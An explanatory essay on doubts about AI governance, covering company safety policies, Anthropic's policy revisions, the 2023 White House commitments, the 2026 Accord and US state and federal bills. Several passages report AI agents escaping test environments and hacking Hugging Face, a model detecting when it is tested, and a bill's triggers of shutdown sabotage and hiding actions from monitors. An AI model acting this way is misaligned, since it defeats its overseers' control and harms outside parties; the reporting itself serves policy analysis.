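# Pessimism about AI governance and the fear of an AI arms race

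## What AI governance was meant to do, and who has lost faith in it

AI governance consists of the laws, agreements, institutions and company rules that regulate how people build and use artificial intelligence. A company may write its own rules for testing a model before release, a legislature may require every company to do so, and governments may agree on limits that none of them would accept alone. Much of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. There are few of them because training these models takes a great deal of compute, meaning specialised chips and running time on them.

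Many people want strong governance because alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the aims that its developers and users intend, remains an unsolved problem. If models become more capable faster than alignment methods improve, someone has to be able to slow down, and competition makes that harder. Race dynamics are the pressure on each competitor to move faster or take more risk because the others might. An arms race is a narrower case in which rival states build up their military power in response to each other. Two companies hurrying to release a better chatbot are subject to race dynamics but are not in an arms race, though public debate often treats the two as the same.

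Pessimism about AI governance is the view that promises, laws and agreements will not keep pace with the technology. Some people who now hold this view helped design the promises.

### The plan of 2024

In April 2026 the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan published *Have we already lost?*, a series of essays on what he and many colleagues had expected two years earlier. The series is one person's recollection, written quickly for a writing residency, but it describes the plan in enough detail to compare it with what happened.

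The plan had three steps. The first was to gain time, mainly through voluntary public commitments from companies. A company would promise to carry on until its models showed a specified dangerous ability, then hold back until its safeguards had caught up. A more distant and less welcome option was for the leader in the race to get far enough ahead to spend many months of its lead on safety. In the second step, developers would build AI systems strong enough to help with research but not strong enough to be a grave threat, and would find ways to align or control them. These methods could be crude, since they had to work only on models that might double or triple researchers' productivity. The third step was to use this extra labour to develop technical and policy solutions for the far more capable systems to come. Chan thinks this step received the least effort, and recalls that many people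 hoped to improvise.

The plan rested on several assumptions. Nobody could halt AI development in the near future, but there might be political will for pauses once the danger was plain. Human researchers lacked the time and ability to solve alignment unaided. Fairly weak AI systems could still do a lot of useful work, and researchers could state the open problems precisely enough to hand them over, even to systems that do well only where results are easy to check. Based on these assumptions, people and money went to Anthropic, to evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities), and to alignment methods that worked on the models of the day. By Chan's account, the community largely carried out its plan.

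In this scheme, governance only had to produce a delay at the right moment. The later steps depended on that delay, which depended on companies keeping their word when doing so became expensive.

The model for the promises came from METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR, which was then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A responsible scaling policy specifies what level of ability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling up its models. The general term for such a document is a frontier safety policy. METR wanted each policy to name the dangerous abilities that would mark a limit, the protections in place, the tests that would give early warning, and how the developer would respond, possibly with a pause, if a model crossed the limit. It also wanted outsiders to have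 some way to check that the developer was following the policy.

In one of METR's examples, a model could guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols for making a biological weapon. Its developer would have to ensure that no user could get such help and that nobody could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. If the developer could not prevent misuse, it would have to keep the model out of use, even inside the company. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to secure the weights as well as it could and develop no more models with such abilities until its security was good enough.

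The attraction was partly political, since people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought the worry premature could both support a rule that would restrict developers only if tests found a danger. METR also saw the policies as practice for regulation. It hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within months, that outsiders would criticise and improve these first versions, and that lawmakers could then draw on the experience. Anthropic published the first such policy that same month, September 2023, according to AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety; Chan's essay dates it to 2024.

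METR wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to fall short and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. It revised this passage a month after publication because readers feared it gave the opposite impression. METR also wrote that if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones rushed on, the policies might even increase the risk. It therefore suggested an exception from the beginning. A developer that had exhausted other means, including intensive advocacy for regulation, might in some scenarios keep scaling, provided it told its employees, its board and the state authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

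Chan calls this document "our original RSP blog post". It carries the organisation's name and no personal byline, and METR credits Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content. Chan was working there by January 2023, according to *Lawrence Chan*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. He was therefore on the staff that produced the post, though it is unclear how much of it he wrote. He has since left METR for Cal OES, California's emergency services office, according to his LawrenceC profile on the forum LessWrong.

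### Five reasons for doubt, and why the answer was still "no"

Chan asks whether the AI safety community has passed a point of no return, after which catastrophe is likely and effectively beyond its control. The second part of *Have we already lost?* gives five reasons why the question had come to seem pressing. He now thinks that companies' unilateral promises are unlikely to hold, because most later policies were looser than Anthropic's and Anthropic has since relaxed its own. Progress has also been fast enough that he cannot rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028. He relies on METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of tasks, measured by how long they take skilled humans, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR first published the trend, which was exponential, in March 2025, and over the following year it held or accelerated.

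His third reason is that ambitious technical research has mostly not succeeded. An example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a model's internal parts how it produces its answers. The fourth is that safety researchers are concentrated at Anthropic. The last is that the Trump administration has explicitly opposed "AI safety", has opposed or revoked many of the measures that Chan had counted as progress, and has made international cooperation less likely by antagonising allies.

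Of these reasons, weak promises and a hostile government are failures of governance itself. Faster progress is not, but it leaves less time for any rule to take effect, so an institution that works as well as it did in 2024 now acts when the models are further along. The disappointing research matters because a reliable technical method would have left less for governance to do.

Some readers disputed parts of the list. Chan had written that the safety community no longer has an independent existence outside Anthropic. One reader called this an exaggeration, since many other organisations exist. Another thought the claim plausible for technical work but false for governance, policy and public opinion. That correction matters for the pessimist's case because independence from the companies counts most in governance. A third reader objected to Chan's harsh language about the administration,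 arguing that nobody can solve a national coordination problem while half the voters feel despised.

The third part of *Have we already lost?* explains why Chan's answer is still "no". Some of his reasons had not changed since 2024. Hardly anyone with power over AI wants to die because of it. The American public distrusts AI and large technology companies, though more because of electricity use and lost jobs than fear of catastrophe. Government AI safety institutes and company safety teams still exist, and many have grown. Chan also sees benefits in some of the bad news. Rapid progress has made the dangers concrete, as when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in spring 2026 because it could exploit weaknesses in software. European governments that have fallen out with Washington might also now act against a reckless American project. Readers pressed him on what a European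 leader could do, and one suggested that the Netherlands could withhold the equipment that Taiwan's chipmakers depend on.

Two further reasons were new. Anthropic, which many had expected to fall behind for lack of compute, had caught up with OpenAI in the quality of its best models. Rough, trial-and-error alignment had also kept working for longer than some had feared. Models were bad at covert action, their written reasoning was fairly honest, and nobody had seen a model deliberately sabotage a developer's work. One reader doubted that this was good news, since forecasts in which models begin to scheme only later also predict good behaviour at this stage. The reader added that early, public evidence of scheming would have been a stronger argument for slowing down than anything Anthropic had yet done. Chan later posted OpenAI's account of an AI agent that had compromised the infrastructure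 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such a break-in is different from sabotage inside a laboratory, but it makes the models' earlier good behaviour less reassuring.

In 2024, conditional promises were the preferred way to gain time, ahead of a large lead for one careful company. By 2026 the promises had weakened, and the company's place near the front of the race had become one of two new reasons for optimism. A researcher who agrees with Chan on this has lost faith in the rules and now depends more on the outcome of the race.

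### One group's plan, and other people's hopes

One reader's objection to the first essay limits what anyone can conclude from the series. The reader wrote that the plan in the essay had been "the Constellation Plan", named after a Berkeley research centre where many safety researchers work, and not the plan of the whole field. Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, had put much of its effort into keeping other plans possible. The reader also disliked Chan's definition of losing, because somebody else can still be able to steer events when the safety community no longer can.

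Gabriel Alfour (2026) describes a rival approach in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*. Alfour originated the Direct Institutional Plan of ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). He argues that most lawmakers had never heard of the risk of extinction, while policy organisations worried about respectability and acted as if the obstacle were persuasion. On this view, the failures of 2024 to 2026 happened because nobody asked lawmakers plainly, which is a more hopeful explanation than Chan's.

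Company employees had a different stake, because in the 2024 plan a safety-minded company at the frontier was supposed to pioneer good rules and earn a say in policy. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Fortune, 2026). Two current employees publicly agreed with some of what he said. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. An earlier Fortune report (2026) quotes him putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and saying that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

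Groups that agree AI governance is failing can still want different laws. Civil-society groups concerned with present harms, such as biased automated decisions, surveillance and lost work, had looked to ordinary law for enforceable rights and for regulators with the power to act on what companies already do. A promise to pause before some future catastrophe would not have satisfied them even if every company had kept it. Some critics of the industry regard talk of catastrophe as a diversion. Cory Doctorow (2026), in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, argues that current techniques will not lead to intelligence, and that worry about intelligent machines is at best a distraction and at worst cynical marketing. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published by Transformer, which covers AI policy, instead criticizes the technical community that raised the alarm. It argues that this community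 did so before building a coalition with broad appeal, and that its hedged demands can rally only so many people.

### What the surveys measure

Surveys show that doubt extends well beyond these circles. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts what they expected by 2035. More than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% thought that domestic institutions such as regulators and courts would keep up with AI development. CFR interprets this as agreement that governance is failing. The 5% figure supports that interpretation better than the 80% figure, because fragmented rules can still be effective. Both figures are forecasts by specialists in foreign policy, not AI.

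Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026. Of these, 67% had little or no confidence that the US government could regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop it responsibly (The Next Web, 2026). The figure for government was up from 62% in 2024 (Pew Research Center, 2026).

The change within the parties was larger. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government on this question, counting people who lean towards each party. By 2026, Democrats had become the more sceptical party (Pew Research Center, *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 2026). The presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between. People's answers therefore probably depend in good part on their trust in whoever is in office, and only partly on their views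 about AI rules.

In an Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey of 1,330 adult US citizens, conducted from 17 February to 20 March 2026, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans. 17% expected AI to be good for the country over the next ten years, while 42% expected it to be harmful. Together with Pew's figures, these results suggest that many Americans want the government to regulate AI but do not trust it to do so. Neither poll specifically sampled safety researchers or company staff, and the evidence that they have lost faith still consists of essays, public posts and resignations.

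### Those who see no failure

Some people prefer minimal AI rules. Chan reports that key members of the US administration oppose AI safety as a cause, and that some of them see it as an attempt at regulatory capture by Anthropic, meaning an effort to shape the rules to its own advantage. On that view, blocking a law does no harm and may spare smaller rivals a burden.

Others see no reason to slow down. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the response to a proposal, defended by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, for slowing AI development to avoid dangerous outcomes from superintelligence. The loudest objection, and in Mowshowitz's opinion in some ways the best, was that superintelligence is not coming soon and that progress is already slow enough. METR's time-horizon measurements count against the claim that progress is slow, but not against the belief that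 regulation does more harm than it prevents, which a person can hold however fast the models improve.

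## Company safety promises and how they loosen

A frontier safety policy is a set of promises that a company will add safeguards or halt if tests show that a model has a named dangerous ability. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023 and logs its changes, so readers can trace a promise from its original wording to its current one.

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and the stricter ASL-3 to models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. The May 2025 version allowed Anthropic to deploy a model if its abilities were still far enough below the policy's thresholds, or if Anthropic had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and retested the model to confirm that it did not need stronger ones.

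That same month the mechanism worked roughly as designed. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic's testers found that Claude Opus 4 might be able to help novices build biological weapons, and the company released it with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic (2026) later said the rule had pushed it to build better classifiers, which screen users' questions and the model's answers. This is the company's own account, but it is specific, and it suggests that a promise with no legal force can still change what engineers work on.

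### Thresholds that are hard to locate

A conditional safety promise depends on the test that triggers it. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but because it was unsure of the risk, it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to do the same.

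The threshold for automated research has been even harder to define. It marks the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) counts the threshold as met if either the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress has doubled, or looks set to, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the effective scale of training grows ninefold. A year at double the pace would multiply it by about 81 (nine times nine).

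Anthropic has reworded this definition twice since February 2026. In April it explained that it meant AI progress itself, not researchers' productivity, which can double without doubling progress. In July it excluded cases where AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors slow it enough to keep the overall pace level. Anthropic argues that such a trend might continue without accelerating. The reasoning is defensible, but it means a company could come to depend on AI for most of its progress without reaching the threshold.

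Anthropic's report on the model Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, concluded with some uncertainty that the model had not met the threshold. The next day, the company told US securities regulators that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research. However, anyone trying to hold Anthropic to its policy must now rely on the company's own forecast to determine when it crossed the threshold.

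### The company marks its own work

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and how to respond to it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. Anthropic must get an outside review if the trust asks for one. It must also get one if a published risk report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. People inside Anthropic's governance structure judge whether a report meets those two conditions, although at least 200 employees see the full report and can object.

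Outside review has begun. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The policies of 2023 did not produce this kind of public disagreement based on private data. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. Competition therefore limits what the public can learn even when a company allows outside review.

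A company that assesses itself also decides how to respond when it falls short. After the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) disclosed four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, changed some test tasks without updating the policy, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and, in one domain, designed tests without the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, and nothing suggests otherwise. But in three of the four cases, its remedy included rewriting or clarifying the rule. For instance, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

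Safety promises are harder to apply when the evidence itself is doubtful, as it was when OpenAI released its Astra model in 2026. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recounts that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks because the model was so good at hacking, which was a costly precaution. The researchers who tested Astra found that it could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and told OpenAI that they could not determine whether it was safe. OpenAI then released the model, which a safety policy permits if it lets the developer decide how much doubt is acceptable.

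### When a rival moves first

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other companies did. It made its safety policy more flexible in October 2024, but still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise in version 3.0 of the policy. It now argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

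The current text separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The two differ most on automated research, where Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even the best-equipped attackers could not cause catastrophe with stolen model weights, and that internal controls restrict everyone up to the chief executive. Anthropic's own plan consists of ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, alignment tests, and published risk reports with outside review. These are substantial projects, but completing them would not prove that Anthropic had reached the recommended level of safety.

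An appendix sets out when competitors' progress or precautions would oblige Anthropic to delay. Anthropic will delay if it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. That delay will last as needed until it can make a strong safety case, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay until it matches their precautions. If a competitor only introduces a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

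These cases do not include a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Pessimists fear this situation most, and Anthropic has not committed to delay in it. The company admits that it will often lack the information to know which case applies. It also writes that it would strongly consider pausing in circumstances the appendix does not cover, which leaves the decision to its judgement at the time.

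METR's 2023 exception for this problem required companies to advocate for regulation and be open with the authorities, and Anthropic's policy keeps some of this. If Anthropic concludes that industry-wide risk is high and defends its own work partly by comparing itself with rivals, it must publish the comparison and describe its efforts to obtain regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must approve. The disclosure is valuable, but a safeguard that once limited risk now requires the company to explain why it exceeded the limit.

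According to Rodriguez, OpenAI's 2025 revision had already reserved the option of relaxing the company's safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Such a clause makes one company's safeguards depend partly on how another behaves, and two companies with clauses like this could each cite the other as a reason to relax their own.

### Revising a promise before it binds

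In 2023 Anthropic said it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that it would not reach one level of danger without having decided what to do about the next. In March 2025 it dropped the commitment to have the next level's tests ready in advance, arguing that abilities do not arrive in neat levels. Two months later it released its first ASL-3 model. When Obsolete asked about this, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". The company later pointed out that it had defined the abilities that would call for ASL-4, but it had not published the early-warning tests that the original promise also covered.

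The change was easy to miss. Anthropic's web page on policy updates mentions the duty it adopted in March 2025, to reconsider its thresholds after each upgrade, but not the duty it gave up. The log at the end of the policy document lists both.

Another revision, which took effect on 14 May 2025, removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Previously Anthropic had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a state. The company reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft by one of the few employees able to carry it out. The security reasoning may be right, but the revision made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic first activated it.

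The largest revision followed the same pattern. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It explained that the policy's higher levels might be impossible for one company to meet, noting that the research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and that the political climate had turned against regulation. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but chose to "restructure the RSP before we reach these higher levels".

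Anthropic had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by its strongest models, whether or not they crossed the threshold, and it published one such report on 10 February. The new policy also requires more regular disclosure than the old one, so the charge of simple evasion does not quite fit. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, concludes that a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it will not follow in practice. GovAI also worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adopting the new reports.

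Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that Anthropic was right to announce the change in advance but argues that it still broke promises that people had relied on. He thinks this will make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another's commitments. He reports that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside Anthropic, thinks the earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. In a companion post, Mowshowitz calls the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic similarly describes the goals in its new safety roadmap as public targets rather than hard commitments.

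Softer goals can still produce results. In February 2026 Anthropic set a target of matching the combined ability of all the outside participants in its reward programme to find weaknesses in its biological-weapons safeguards. It met the target in October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). It has also postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the delay and that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Chief executive Dario Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. The delay is good evidence that companies sometimes give up time for safety. It is weaker evidence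 about promises, because Anthropic chose both the length of the delay and the standard that would end it.

### Scoring the promises of 2023

Each company drafts the promises in its own safety policy, but in 2023 the White House tried a common set. Seven companies signed eight commitments in July, and eight more companies signed in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) records that Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included adversarial testing, protection of model weights, watermarks, and research on social harms.

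Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording. They then searched for evidence published by each of the 16 companies through the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%, and Apple came last with 13.3%.

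The differences between commitments are more informative than the ranking. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. Companies averaged only 17% on protecting model weights, and 11 scored zero. (The paper elsewhere gives the average as 22.9%, which is impossible with 11 zeros and a top score of two thirds.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements that counted as sharing non-public information with the government. The average for watermarking was 92.2%, but many companies earned full marks because they made no audio or image models. The eight that did make them averaged 83.9%.

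A company with a low score may still have kept its commitments. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies chose to publish, but most of the commitments did not require publication, and there are good reasons to keep security measures secret. Some of the firms also developed few models of their own, so they had little to protect. A high score does not show that a promise had any effect, because the company might have done the same work without it. The study's best-supported finding is that nobody created a way to monitor the commitments, so eighteen months later outsiders still could not tell which ones the companies had kept.

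### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump, who opposes new AI safety rules, signed the next shared set of promises with six executives. It is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI). Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the accord to a series of disclosures that models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had reached beyond their test environments.

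The signatories agreed to four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
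- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The third and fourth layers only partly address the weakness of self-assessment. The auditor's task is to establish whether controls "are operating as intended", according to the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An auditor could therefore confirm that a control does what the company intended without asking whether that is enough. The Accord contains no thresholds and no promise to halt. It also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard notes, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

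The Accord creates no legal duty and carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks welcomed it as companies accepting responsibility. The Accord itself says that turning its steps into law may make sense as the technology evolves. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) warns that the meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

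On 3 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing the internal controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By the same date, each company "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet to review compliance. SpaceX attended the meeting in place of xAI. These dates make the Accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, at least on whether a team, an auditor and a committee exist.

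### How a broken promise could become deception

A voluntary promise may have legal consequences once a company makes it publicly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices, which also covers AI companies. To prove deception, the agency must show that a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and that it matters to their decisions. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

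If a company falsely tells customers that an independent auditor checks its safety controls, the FTC could compare the claim with the company's conduct and argue that businesses chose the product partly because of that claim. The usual result would be an order to stop, with fines if the company later violated the order. A promise about the future is a harder case, because a company can sincerely intend to pause at some threshold and later change its mind. If it announces the change before reaching the threshold, the FTC would have to argue that the original promise was misleading when made, or that customers continued to rely on it.

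The theory therefore works best against specific claims about present practice. It is of little use against a goal that a company "aims" to meet, and it may encourage lawyers to replace firm promises with vague ones. Politics also affects how readily the FTC would use the theory. Crowell & Moring lists the FTC among the bodies investigating alleged harms from AI more aggressively. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of four officials leading the task force that Trump created in October to coordinate federal AI policy and keep the United States ahead.

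### Promises as drafts of law

Defenders of voluntary commitments reply that they help bring about laws, as METR had hoped in 2023, and there is evidence for this. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. At the 2024 Seoul summit, companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which center on such frameworks. Anthropic says the policies also informed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, all of which call on frontier developers to write and publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz, a critic of the 2026 revision, agrees that they informed the two American laws.

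Lawmakers, however, mainly adopted the duty to have a framework and publish it. They adopted less of the promise to stop if safeguards were inadequate, and Anthropic had withdrawn its own unconditional version of that promise by February 2026. A company can also satisfy the law with a document separate from its voluntary policy, as Anthropic does with its Frontier Compliance Framework. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms appear in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls this framework weaker than the voluntary policy and objects that it has no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. Amodei answered Calvin's wider criticisms with a list of costly choices that included support for SB 53, strict biological filters and the delayed release of Mythos.

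Laws can also shape voluntary promises. Crowell & Moring compare the Accord's external auditors to a system for validating AI auditors that California enacted at about the same time, and find many of the Accord's principles in state laws and in a bill before Congress. The companies that signed the 2023 commitments intended to follow them until regulation on the same subjects came into force. By the time the White House asked for new voluntary commitments three years later, the states had begun to write binding rules.

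## Why laws arrive late or weakened

METR and others hoped that the company policies of 2023 would lead to legislation, because a law applies to every developer it covers and officials can punish those who ignore it. But a bill can be weakened, delayed or blocked at many stages. Its sponsors can draft it too narrowly, companies can lobby for softer terms, and one senator can stop a quick vote. Later a governor can veto it, a federal rule can override it, or an amendment can postpone it, and even a law that takes effect still has to be enforced.

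### A bill that missed its own target

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives. Under the bill, developers would have to keep the technical means to block users, cut a model's compute, disable particular abilities or shut the model down. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the secretary of homeland security could order these steps after certain incidents, including a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from monitoring systems, and unintended behaviour that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger, and the company would carry it out itself.

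As introduced, the bill would probably not have covered the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the company must offer the system to others. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. A lawyer might argue that the test ended once the agent was inside another company's systems, but the second condition would still exclude the model. An exception for testing makes some sense, since developers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour in tests and might search for it less thoroughly if every discovery risked a federal order. But the exception might also exclude the intrusions Anthropic disclosed that summer, which began in cybersecurity tests.

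The bill would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million in compute to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. It would not cover a new company with a dangerous model and few customers. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, wants it passed before this Congress ends in January, after which he would have to reintroduce it.

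### What California and New York took out

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to follow written safety protocols, test for the ability to cause mass harm, be able to shut the models down and submit to outside audits. Anthropic asked for changes, and in August Wiener accepted several of them. The amended bill no longer let the attorney general seek penalties for poor safety practices before any harm had occurred, although a court could still halt a dangerous operation. Wiener also dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models, but OpenAI still opposed the bill.

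California's legislature passed SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry. Newsom himself said that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked a working group to study the question and recommend best practices, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

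Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it the first state law aimed at catastrophic risks from advanced AI. It took effect on 1 January 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out the main duties, which apply to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new frontier model. Every three months, they must send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Each violation, including a company's failure to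 follow its own published framework, carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

Wiener left the outside audits of SB 1047 out of SB 53, though he has predicted that they could return under California's next governor.

Amendments weakened New York's law after the legislature had passed it. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as legislators passed it in mid-2025, required developers to write protocols against "critical harm" and publish a redacted version, according to the law firm ZwillGen. It also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. That bar would have written into law the central promise of the 2023 policies, that a developer would hold back a model it could not make safe. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the bar and brought the text close to SB 53, then signed the act in December 2025. The New York law is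 still stricter than SB 53 in requiring more detailed frameworks and in giving companies 72 hours, not 15 days, to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### One objection in the Senate

A US senator can ask for unanimous consent to pass a bill without a recorded vote. A single objection ends the attempt. The bill can still pass, but its sponsor then needs time in committee and on the floor, and usually 60 votes to end debate.

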